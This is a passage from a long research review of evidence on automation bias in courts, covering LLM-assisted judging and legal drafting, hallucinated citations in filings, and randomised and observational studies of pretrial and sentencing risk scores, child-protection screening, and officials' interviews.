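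Errors in well-written output are also hard to notice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) cites three studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations, as well as evidence that the reasons a model gives do not always match the process that produced its answer. A judge can therefore read a model's reasons and still not know how it reached its conclusion.

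Fabricated citations are the best-known error. Case citations follow a regular pattern, so a model that predicts likely text can combine plausible party names, a court and a year into a reference to a case that never existed. Some legal research tools try to prevent this by first searching a database of real cases and giving the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, but errors remain. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading tools of this kind "hallucinated" in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers. That figure includes false statements of law and citations of real sources that did not support the claim, as well as invented cases.

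### A trial with sitting judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which took place in Pakistan. The researchers worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, retrieved passages from about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes, and cited them in footnotes that judges could open. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

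Districts where more judges had JudgeGPT and training resolved more cases. Where about 20 per cent of judges had both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals per resolved case fell by less than 1 per cent.

This estimate is less secure than the size of the trial suggests. The court records give totals by district, not by judge, and they end in 2024, before the control group took its course. The researchers therefore had to compare districts that had more early trainees with districts that had fewer. If the whole gain came from that 20 per cent of judges, and they had average caseloads, each would have resolved nearly a third more cases. That is a large increase for a tool that judges used mainly for legal research and help with writing.

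Mehmood and colleagues also used a GPT model to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model chose the later opinion in about 59 per cent of pairs from judges with JudgeGPT and the training, and 42 per cent of pairs from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample agreed with the model's choices 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other, which reduces the concern that the model might favour prose like its own.

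The trial did not test whether judges accepted JudgeGPT's mistakes. Appeals are a poor substitute, because a litigant has to notice an error and be able to afford a challenge. The chat logs offer some indirect evidence. In nearly 60 per cent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had apparently already decided the outcome and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked the model to do something close to judging, such as working out the right decision or writing an opinion with little guidance. The logs do not show what judges did with the answers, which they may have wanted only to test their own views.

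Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has a language model draft a ruling after he has decided the case, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The draft then cannot influence his initial decision. However, judges sometimes discover while writing that their reasons do not hold up. A judge who leaves the drafting to a model may miss this, because the model can write a plausible opinion for either side.

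### Law students with and without a model

Worledge and colleagues measured uncritical acceptance more directly in a study of default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In the Los Angeles court they studied, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people checking the creditor's claim. The staff spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough that it should have refused.

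In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone. Others saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which assessed whether the case met each legal requirement and quoted the relevant passages, with links to the original pages.

The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. This happened in only a few cases for each requirement, and correct advice helped more often than wrong advice hurt.

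Average accuracy can be misleading when most cases are valid. One requirement was that the creditor prove the date of the last payment and sue within four years of it. Of 204 reviews in each group, 32 concerned cases that failed this requirement. The published rates imply roughly these results:

| Reviewer | Defects found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 29 of 32 | 42 | 78% |
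| Students with the assistant | 31 of 32 | 23 | 88% |
| Someone who approved every case | 0 of 32 | 0 | 84% |

A reviewer who approved everything would have been more accurate than the unassisted students, but would have caught no defects and so been no help to defendants. The assistant helped here mostly by reducing false alarms. Across all the requirements, assisted students found about 75 of 89 defects, and unassisted students found about 67. This is encouraging, but nearly all of the difference came from two requirements, and assisted students found one fewer defect on the debtor's address.

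The task also suited the tool, because a reviewer can confirm a payment date by opening one page, whereas a claim about what the law requires may take hours to check. Worledge and colleagues cite other research suggesting that links to evidence reduce overreliance, but every student with the assistant had these links, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped. The students also used the assistant for only one session, which was probably too short for them to become complacent.

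Experiments on legal writing provide less evidence about reliance. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 follow-up led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, 127 students completed six tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved work quality on four of the six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). AI World (2026) reports that students using Vincent AI submitted about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. These results cover only the errors that students failed to catch, so researchers would also need to count the errors students removed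 to measure how carefully they checked.

In 2026, Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested whether relying on a model early in a project leaves people less able to check its work later. They studied about 100 law students, some of whom used AI in the first stage of a project and then had to continue without it. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that early use did not reduce their later understanding of the law, and the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that these students did better in the later stage. According to TaxProf Blog, AI also tended to improve weak first drafts and make excellent ones worse. Some of that pattern could be chance, because an unusually good first draft is often partly due to luck.

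Some people may start checking only after a bad experience. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. But this difference could also arise because students who check more find more fabrications.

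Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which sitting judges reviewed a model's drafts with errors planted in them.

### Models deciding alone

Other experiments test whether a model could do the judge's job, rather than how its advice affects judges. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal. It followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while professional judges in the same experiment did the opposite. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This shows consistency, but the average sentence is not necessarily right. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber and concluded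 that they could not yet replace human judges.

### Invented authorities in court filings

*Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury claim against an airline, made fabricated citations famous. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six non-existent decisions that ChatGPT had produced. One lawyer had done the research and another had signed the brief, but neither had found and read the cases. The airline's lawyers and the judge checked the citations and challenged them. The claimant's lawyers then stood by the cases and submitted supposed copies, also written by ChatGPT. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

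Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about fake legal content generated by AI. It contained 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 cases in the United States.

Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count fake citations that no court addressed. The total also includes warnings, so it is not a count of punishments. Vaquill AI downloaded the data and found 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in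 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to the October update.

Some lawyers in these cases had used tools built for legal work. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case in a federal appeals court, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. A Colorado lawyer discovered his fake citations before a hearing but did not alert the court, and he falsely blamed an intern. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan wrote that the government had probably cited an AI-generated case in an immigration matter.

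### Judges' own rulings

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from AI tools. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's decision in a securities lawsuit contained false quotations and misreported case outcomes. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law in dispute. In later letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT to help draft the decision, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order.

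In each case, the person who used the tool did not correct its errors, the draft skipped the chambers' usual review, and the court issued the ruling in the judge's name. Lawyers for the parties then spotted the mistakes. In a default judgment, there may be no opposing lawyer to catch such errors.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

The number of cases in Charlotin's database depends on four things:

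recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with invented material × share that nobody corrects before filing × share that a court exposes

Nobody knows how many documents drafted with AI American lawyers filed in the period that produced the 361 cases. If they filed 100,000, about one in 280 led to an entry; if they filed 10 million, about one in 28,000 did. The number of entries could rise because more lawyers use AI, because they check its output less, or because opponents and judges have learned what to look for.

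In a 2026 survey, more than 60 per cent of responding federal judges had used AI at least once in their judicial work, and 22.4 per cent used it weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). However, beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* notes that only 112 of the 502 judges approached responded, and these figures do not measure how many rulings AI helped to write. The two withdrawn rulings show that review in a judge's chambers can fail, but neither they nor the survey establishes how often it does.

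The database probably misses subtler errors more often than invented cases. A quick search can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it. A model's one-sided summary of the evidence may be even harder to notice, and it could influence a ruling without introducing any false citations.

The experiments with judges and students mostly used GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and o1-preview, which are old by late 2026, so the error rates they found may be higher than those of current tools. But people may check a better model less. If a model invents a case in one draft in 10 and lawyers catch 90 per cent of the fakes, one filing in 100 contains a fake. If a better model invents a case in one draft in 100 but lawyers catch only half, one filing in 200 contains a fake, so a tenfold drop in the model's error rate only halves the number of fakes that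 reach the court.

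## Field studies of risk scores in use

Field studies of risk scores follow officials who decide whether to release people or keep them in jail. Researchers can rarely control which cases come with a score, but in two American trials they showed judges the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of bail cases.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a commissioner decides whether people still in custody after an arrest get a signature bond, which lets them leave on a promise to return, or cash bail, which they must pay before leaving. The hearing typically lasts three to seven minutes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2017. Staff gave the commissioner a printout only in cases with even case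 numbers. It showed risk scores for missing court, new crime and violent crime, the criminal history they were based on, and a recommendation based on the scores and local policy.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the recommendations with the decisions in 1,891 cases from the trial's first year.

| Recommendation | Decision | Cases without printout | Cases with printout |
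|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but that is the agreement rate for cases where the commissioner never saw the recommendation.

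The commissioner set cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases with or without the printout, but the printout changed who received it. Seeing the printout raised the share of people given cash bail from 43 to 52 per cent when the recommendation was cash bail, and lowered it from 15 to 11 per cent when the recommendation was a signature bond. These shifts cancelled out, which helps to explain why the first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found little overall effect on decisions.

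The commissioner departed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases without the printout and 24.5 per cent with it, a fall of nearly a fifth. In the Florida experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, disagreements between laypeople and the program also fell by a fifth. The tasks differ, but there is no sign here that the commissioner resisted the advice more than the online volunteers did.

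### Judging decisions when half the outcomes are missing

Researchers have a harder time finding out whether the printout improved decisions, because they can see how people behave on release only if a judge releases them. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a commissioner hears 100 cases, grants 75 signature bonds and sets cash bail in the other 25. Police later arrest 20 of the 75, so he made 20 mistakes by being too lenient. He also made a mistake each time he set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but nobody knows how often that happened. His total could be anywhere from 20 to 45.

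A randomised trial partly solves this problem. Suppose the commissioner sees a score in another 100 cases, again grants 75 signature bonds, and police arrest 17 of those people. Because the trial assigns cases at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people, N, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The commissioner granted one to 55 of them in the first group and 58 in the second, so N − 55 and N − 58 people respectively faced cash bail needlessly. Whatever N is, the score prevented three needless bail decisions and three mistaken releases.

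The real changes were smaller and less consistent. The same subtraction, applied to the counts that Imai and colleagues published, gives an error rate about 1.7 percentage points lower with the printout for new arrests and about 0.8 points higher for missed court dates. Chance could easily have produced either difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data, also found no significant change in the commissioner's errors.

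The trial was probably too small to detect a plausible effect on accuracy, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it reasonably powered. The printout moved only about 6 decisions in 100 towards the recommendation. If two-thirds of those changes were improvements and one-third were mistakes, the error rate would fall by about two percentage points, but a simple comparison of the new-arrest counts has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

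*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the full 30-month trial. New criminal activity occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the printout and 27 per cent without it. There was also no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

They offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail itself may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could not have reduced crime much by improving bail decisions.

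Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the recommendations had replaced the commissioner's decisions. The trial included no such cases, so they could calculate only a range of possible error rates. Even so, following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail, since the instrument recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases and the commissioner imposed it in 25 per cent.

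Whether that makes the recommendations worse overall depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the commissioner if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. For violent crime, the evidence favours the commissioner at ratios of 0.35 and above. It did not favour the instrument at any ratio that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried. Llama 3, an open-source language model, also did worse than the commissioner when they gave it the same facts.

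This reflects the county's policy as well as the scores, because local rules turned the scores into recommendations. A more lenient cut-off would have produced fewer needless recommendations of cash bail.

### One commissioner

The trial covered many defendants but very few decision-makers. Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings, according to Greiner and colleagues. More cases give a more precise estimate of how the printout affected him, but little evidence of how it would affect someone else.

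He called the tool the best he had, believed it improved his decisions, and said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on outcomes. In hearings, he often asked the lawyers to explain why their proposals differed from the printout, and if nobody had mentioned it by the end of a case, a member of staff frequently did.

Several details of the trial make 5.6 points an uncertain measure of Hanson's reliance on the scores. He said that experience had made him better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If those guesses affected his decisions, the two groups of cases became more alike, and the trial understated the effect. Raji and Liu used the county's data to simulate how other ways of assigning the printouts might change the estimate, but their results depend on assumptions about how judges respond.

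Hanson also looked first at the score for missing court and the facts behind it, and paid less attention to the recommendation. The agreement rate could therefore understate the score's influence. For example, if the recommendation was cash bail and a high score for missing court led him to raise the amount from $300 to $800, the table would record agreement either way. The trial did find that bail types and amounts varied less when he had the printout.

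The 5.6 points could instead overstate the effect of the scores. The printout also listed past convictions and missed court dates, some of which he might not otherwise have known about, and he may have been responding partly to those facts.

### The second trial, in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The judges read the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and whatever criminal history they chose to look up, then entered a decision online without a hearing. In a random half of cases, they also saw the Public Safety Assessment.

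The Utah judges were much stricter than the instrument recommended. When they did not have the assessment, they released about 18 per cent of people without cash bail, although the instrument recommended this for about two-thirds. Their decisions matched the recommendations in about 42 per cent of cases without the assessment and 48 per cent with it. Among people whom the instrument recommended releasing, the share released without cash bail rose from about 20 per cent when judges did not have the assessment to 28 per cent when they did.

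Seeing the tool's recommendation raised agreement with it by about six percentage points in both Utah and Dane County. The overall agreement rate was higher in Dane County mainly because the commissioner's own views were closer to the recommendations than the Utah judges' were. The overall rates therefore don't measure how much the judges or the commissioner relied on the tool.

The effect on the overall use of cash bail also varied, with hardly any change in Dane County and a fall of about five percentage points in Utah. Whether such a fall is an improvement depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues found that the more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the stronger the case generally became for showing judges the assessment.

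### Before and after a score arrives

Elsewhere, researchers have mostly had to compare decisions before and after a court adopted a score, which can be misleading if other practices changed around the same time. In the year before the Dane County trial, the county cut the average wait for a first hearing from about 65 to 48 hours. During the trial, it stopped requiring drug tests for every defendant and began texting some defendants reminders of their court dates. A before-and-after study there might have credited the Public Safety Assessment with the effects of these changes.

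Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that the score influenced judges, who gave high-scoring defendants longer sentences than before and low-scoring ones shorter sentences. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version (2024), they also found no detectable fall in imprisonment, which they attributed to judges' departures from the recommendations.

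Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the scores' fading influence in Virginia as evidence against automation bias, which one might expect to grow as judges get used to a tool. The decline is evidence against growing dependence, but it doesn't show that judges gave the scores the right weight at first, or that they later ignored them for good reasons. Judges may have noticed that the scores predicted poorly, or gone back to old habits. The child protection workers studied by Haim and Vaithianathan also responded less to a score after the first months.

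Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, apart from the longer sentences for black defendants, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences in Virginia than the score implied. Not every departure from the score is a failed prediction. Judges might reasonably think that a young offender deserves a lighter sentence even if he is likely to offend again, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

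Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They had to assume that people in prison would, if released, have behaved like released people with the same score. If judges had noticed signs of danger that the score missed, reoffending would have risen by more than they estimated.

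In an earlier brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) treat Kentucky as a companion case to Virginia and argue that the effect of a risk score depends crucially on how judges use it. Alex Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions shows how judges' choices can create a racial gap. As *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises the study, the gap in jailing between black and white defendants widened after judges began to receive scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

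The first of these patterns can produce a gap even if no judge treats anyone differently because of race. Suppose two counties each have 100 defendants recommended for release. In the first, 90 are white and 10 are black, and judges release 80 per cent of each group. In the second, 50 are white and 50 are black, and judges release 60 per cent of each group. Across both counties, judges release 73 per cent of the white defendants and 63 per cent of the black ones. In the second pattern, the same score led to different treatment. This fits selective adherence, though the judges may also have responded to other differences between the cases.

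Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that judges in New York City do not follow the recommendations of the city's assessment and are not consistent across races.

Pooling the observational studies makes risk scores look more favourable, but it does not make the evidence more reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues of 22 studies, in which people had lower odds of imprisonment where courts and agencies had adopted risk assessments, with an odds ratio of 0.63. They call this a small reduction, but if 40 per cent of people had gone to prison before, it would bring that down to about 30 per cent. Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Some of the fall may have come from other reforms introduced alongside the scores.

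### Which overrides help

A judge who overrides a risk score may be using relevant information that the score leaves out, or she may be reacting to something irrelevant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions by 62 judges to distinguish these possibilities. The judges received cases at random, which helps with selective labels when some judges are more lenient than others. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70 from an equivalent group, the first judge's cases show how some of the people the second judge jailed would have behaved.

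Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of these judges made better decisions than they would have by following the algorithm's recommendations, while others made worse ones. The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose case files mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups used information from outside the score, but the more successful judges chose it better. With only 62 judges, the evidence is suggestive and doesn't settle which facts should justify an override.

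Better tools may also deserve more deference than the ones courts now use. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model and compared its predictions with judges' real bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. If those estimates are right, judges who often overrode such a model would probably be relying on it too little. Frequent overrides did no measurable harm in Dane County, where the recommendations were worse than the commissioner's own decisions.

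### When the displayed score was wrong

A software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study what officials do when a fault makes a score wrong, which none of these studies shows. The officials were child protection staff, not judges. They answered calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. From August 2016, a computer gave most calls a score from 1 to 20. If it estimated a high enough risk that a child would later be removed from home, it also marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

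The software had miscalculated some of the scores' inputs, often recording a zero when there was a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used a dataset of 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction to compare recalculated scores with the ones staff had seen.

The tool influenced the staff's decisions. They investigated about 45 per cent of all calls both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent for the highest-risk calls. They did not follow the tool blindly, however. They investigated 66 per cent of all the calls it marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake.

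Staff were particularly good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30 per cent of the others. After investigation, the agency opened cases for more than half of the families in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the staff's suspicions were often justified.

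Staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct ones. In the terms used for automation bias, they avoided many errors of omission but may have made more errors of commission. The 57 per cent figure also calls for caution. It is well above the average for all calls, and nobody knows how many of these calls staff would have investigated without the mark. Many of the errors were small, so some of the calls may have been just below the cut-off and worth investigating anyway.

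The staff also had advantages that a judge may lack. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records in another system, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The error affected the score but not the records, so staff could still find the correct information. They would have been much less likely to notice an error in the records themselves. A judge faces that problem when a risk score is based on a mistaken conviction that also appears in the case file.

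For judges, the closest evidence concerns human error. The same paper cites a study of Maryland courts, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high because of these errors, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent crimes.

### Systems that officials rarely override

Officials are said to override two Spanish systems only rarely, the opposite of the American bail tools' reputation. RisCanvi assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia pose, and VioGén helps the Spanish police assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Even an override rate of a few per cent would not prove that officials defer to these systems.

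Officials might have reached the same result on their own, especially if they supplied the answers used to calculate the rating. An official who already thinks a man is dangerous may answer the borderline questions accordingly, and the rating will then match her view because her judgement influenced it.

Institutional pressure could also keep overrides rare. An official who lowers a rating may have to justify it in writing, and may expect blame if somebody is later killed. If she follows the system, she can put part of the blame on it. But procedural requirements do not always stop overrides. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a marked call uninvestigated, and they still did so in about a third of cases.

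An agency could distinguish between these explanations by having officials record their own ratings for a random sample of cases before seeing the system's. If the two ratings matched in 95 per cent of cases, a low override rate would mostly reflect agreement. If they matched in 70 per cent but officials overrode the system in only 5 per cent, the system or the pressure to follow it would be changing many decisions.

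### Do judges overrely on risk scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on these systems or use them as a mental shortcut. They are right that American judges do not automatically follow risk-score recommendations. The Dane County commissioner rejected about a quarter of the recommendations he saw, and the Utah judges rejected more than half. But a judge can reject many recommendations and still give the scores too much weight.

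In Dane County, the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people so poorly that they may have deserved very little weight. Yet Danser and colleagues report that among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 55 per cent received cash bail when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 42 per cent when he did not. That 13-point difference is more than twice the average effect on agreement. Across the whole trial, the changed decisions did not measurably reduce crime or missed court dates. The commissioner's reliance on the score seems large enough to matter, though these results do not prove that he relied on it too much.

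The average effect also fits two different ways of using the printout. The commissioner might have given it a little weight in every case, or he might have ignored it in 89 cases out of 100 and followed it without question in the other 11. If he would have made the same decision anyway in about half of those 11, agreement would rise by between five and six points, as it did.

At least one hearing in the county resembled the second pattern. PBS Wisconsin describes a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence for a signature bond. Asmus, the official deciding the case, called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Using a score to decide a close case may be sensible, but only if the score predicts well in such cases.

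Even a small average effect can change decisions for many people. The county held about 2,200 eligible hearings in the trial's first year. If the commissioner had received a printout in all of them, an effect of 5.6 points would have changed the decision for at least 120 people.

The evidence is also narrow, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that future research may change their conclusion. Both randomised trials tested the same instrument, and most of the Dane County results come from one man. Many of the judges in these studies had probably learned to decide cases before they saw a score. The Allegheny County study raises the question of whether staff hired after a tool is introduced will be as good at noticing its mistakes, and the same question applies to new judges.

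## Interviews, workplace observation and surveys

Court records can show that a judge departed from a risk score, but they rarely show why. She may have distrusted the tool, never opened the report, or worried about press coverage of a release. Researchers can explore these reasons by interviewing officials or watching them at work. They can also learn about practices that the data don't record, such as an officer adjusting the answers behind a score until the result matches his own opinion.

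The main weakness of interviews and surveys is that people are poor judges of their own biases. In the German dice experiments, the number rolled affected the sentences lawyers gave, even though most of them called it irrelevant. Professionals also have reasons to present themselves as independent, especially if a defence lawyer may later question them on the same subject. Observation lets researchers compare what people say with what they do, but an observer who sees someone follow an algorithm's recommendation cannot tell whether that person relied on it or reached the same conclusion independently.

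### Resistance in police departments and courts

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Brayne and Christin combine fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Sarah Brayne interviewed, observed and rode along with Los Angeles police officers between 2013 and 2018, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020). One of the department's programmes, Operation Laser, ranked people labelled "chronic offenders". Brayne had expected the police to embrace such technology. But Undark's *A Calculating Look at Criminal Justice* (2018) reports that officers did not always collect all the data and left the automatic locators in their cars switched off. Managers could use the same equipment to monitor the officers.

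Police and court staff both feared that predictive tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely, so they dragged their feet and obscured data. Angèle Christin's earlier *Algorithms in practice* (2017) found that legal professionals also criticised algorithms openly and gamed them. Web journalists did much the same with the algorithms in their work, so the reaction is not unique to criminal justice.

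This resistance does not show that staff were checking the tools' output, since an officer can switch off a locator to avoid his manager's attention without testing any predictions. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than replacing it.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites research on gaming, in which court officers adjusted risk assessments to bring the results closer to their own evaluations. One judge whom Esthappan interviewed valued the risk assessment as neutral between the prosecution and the defence. If an officer has adjusted the answers, the result partly reflects the officer's opinion. If the officer also recommends detention, the judge may count the same opinion twice, once in the assessment and once in the recommendation.

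Officials can also ignore a tool without distrusting machines. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) identifies three organisational reasons why Pennsylvania judges did not use a risk assessment instrument designed for sentencing: counties had different norms for presentence reports, the state's sentencing commission had altered the instrument after years of opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it. The commission's early analysis found that the instrument had no effect on sentencing. Many judges may not have consulted the score, so this finding alone does not show that they weighed it and rejected it.

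### Judges who doubt the scores and use them anyway

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts, or 44 per cent of those assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

Many of the judges doubted the scores. They worried that old convictions counted for too much, that unemployment was a poor indicator of whether someone was dangerous, and that the criminal history might be incomplete. But they still used the scores when they were short of time or information. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said that he looked into the reasons for a high score to see whether he agreed with it, but that when he had rushed into court unprepared, he opened the file and went straight to the number.

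Fear of publicity also affected decisions. If a judge releases someone who then hurts another person, the case may make the news, but a needless detention rarely attracts attention. In two of the counties, judges had to stand for re-election. Judge Hall said he sometimes cited the score to justify setting bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When judges went against a score, they often used a stock phrase beginning with "despite". A transcript of such a hearing would be a poor guide to the score's influence, because the judge might cite the score only to defend a decision she had already made.

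Esthappan concludes that judges used the scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions, but the examples are more mixed. Judge Hall used a score to defend a more lenient decision, and Judge Garcia overrode scores in both directions. She dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months after interviewing her, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because the charge involved a high-capacity ammunition magazine. This matched what she had said about weapons, but the hearing does not show whether the override was right. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure the effect on outcomes.

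Some quantitative evidence supports the role of public pressure. Esthappan cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that judges became more likely to depart from scores in a punitive direction after prominent events, such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime. Such an arrest is almost no evidence of the next defendant's risk, so judges who override the score in response are exercising independent judgement, but not better informed judgement.

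A national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, also suggests that judges sometimes follow pretrial risk scores they do not agree with. In the survey, 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79 per cent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 per cent usually acted in line with a tool they did not usually agree with. Some may have reached the same decision for other reasons, and others may have wanted protection from criticism.

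### How software changed a DNA laboratory

*'Is your accuser me, or is it the software?'* (Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach, 2023) studies DNA analysts, who depended on software much more than these judges did. It draws on interviews with ten analysts at a large urban laboratory that used STRmix and with a defence lawyer, and on ten court opinions.

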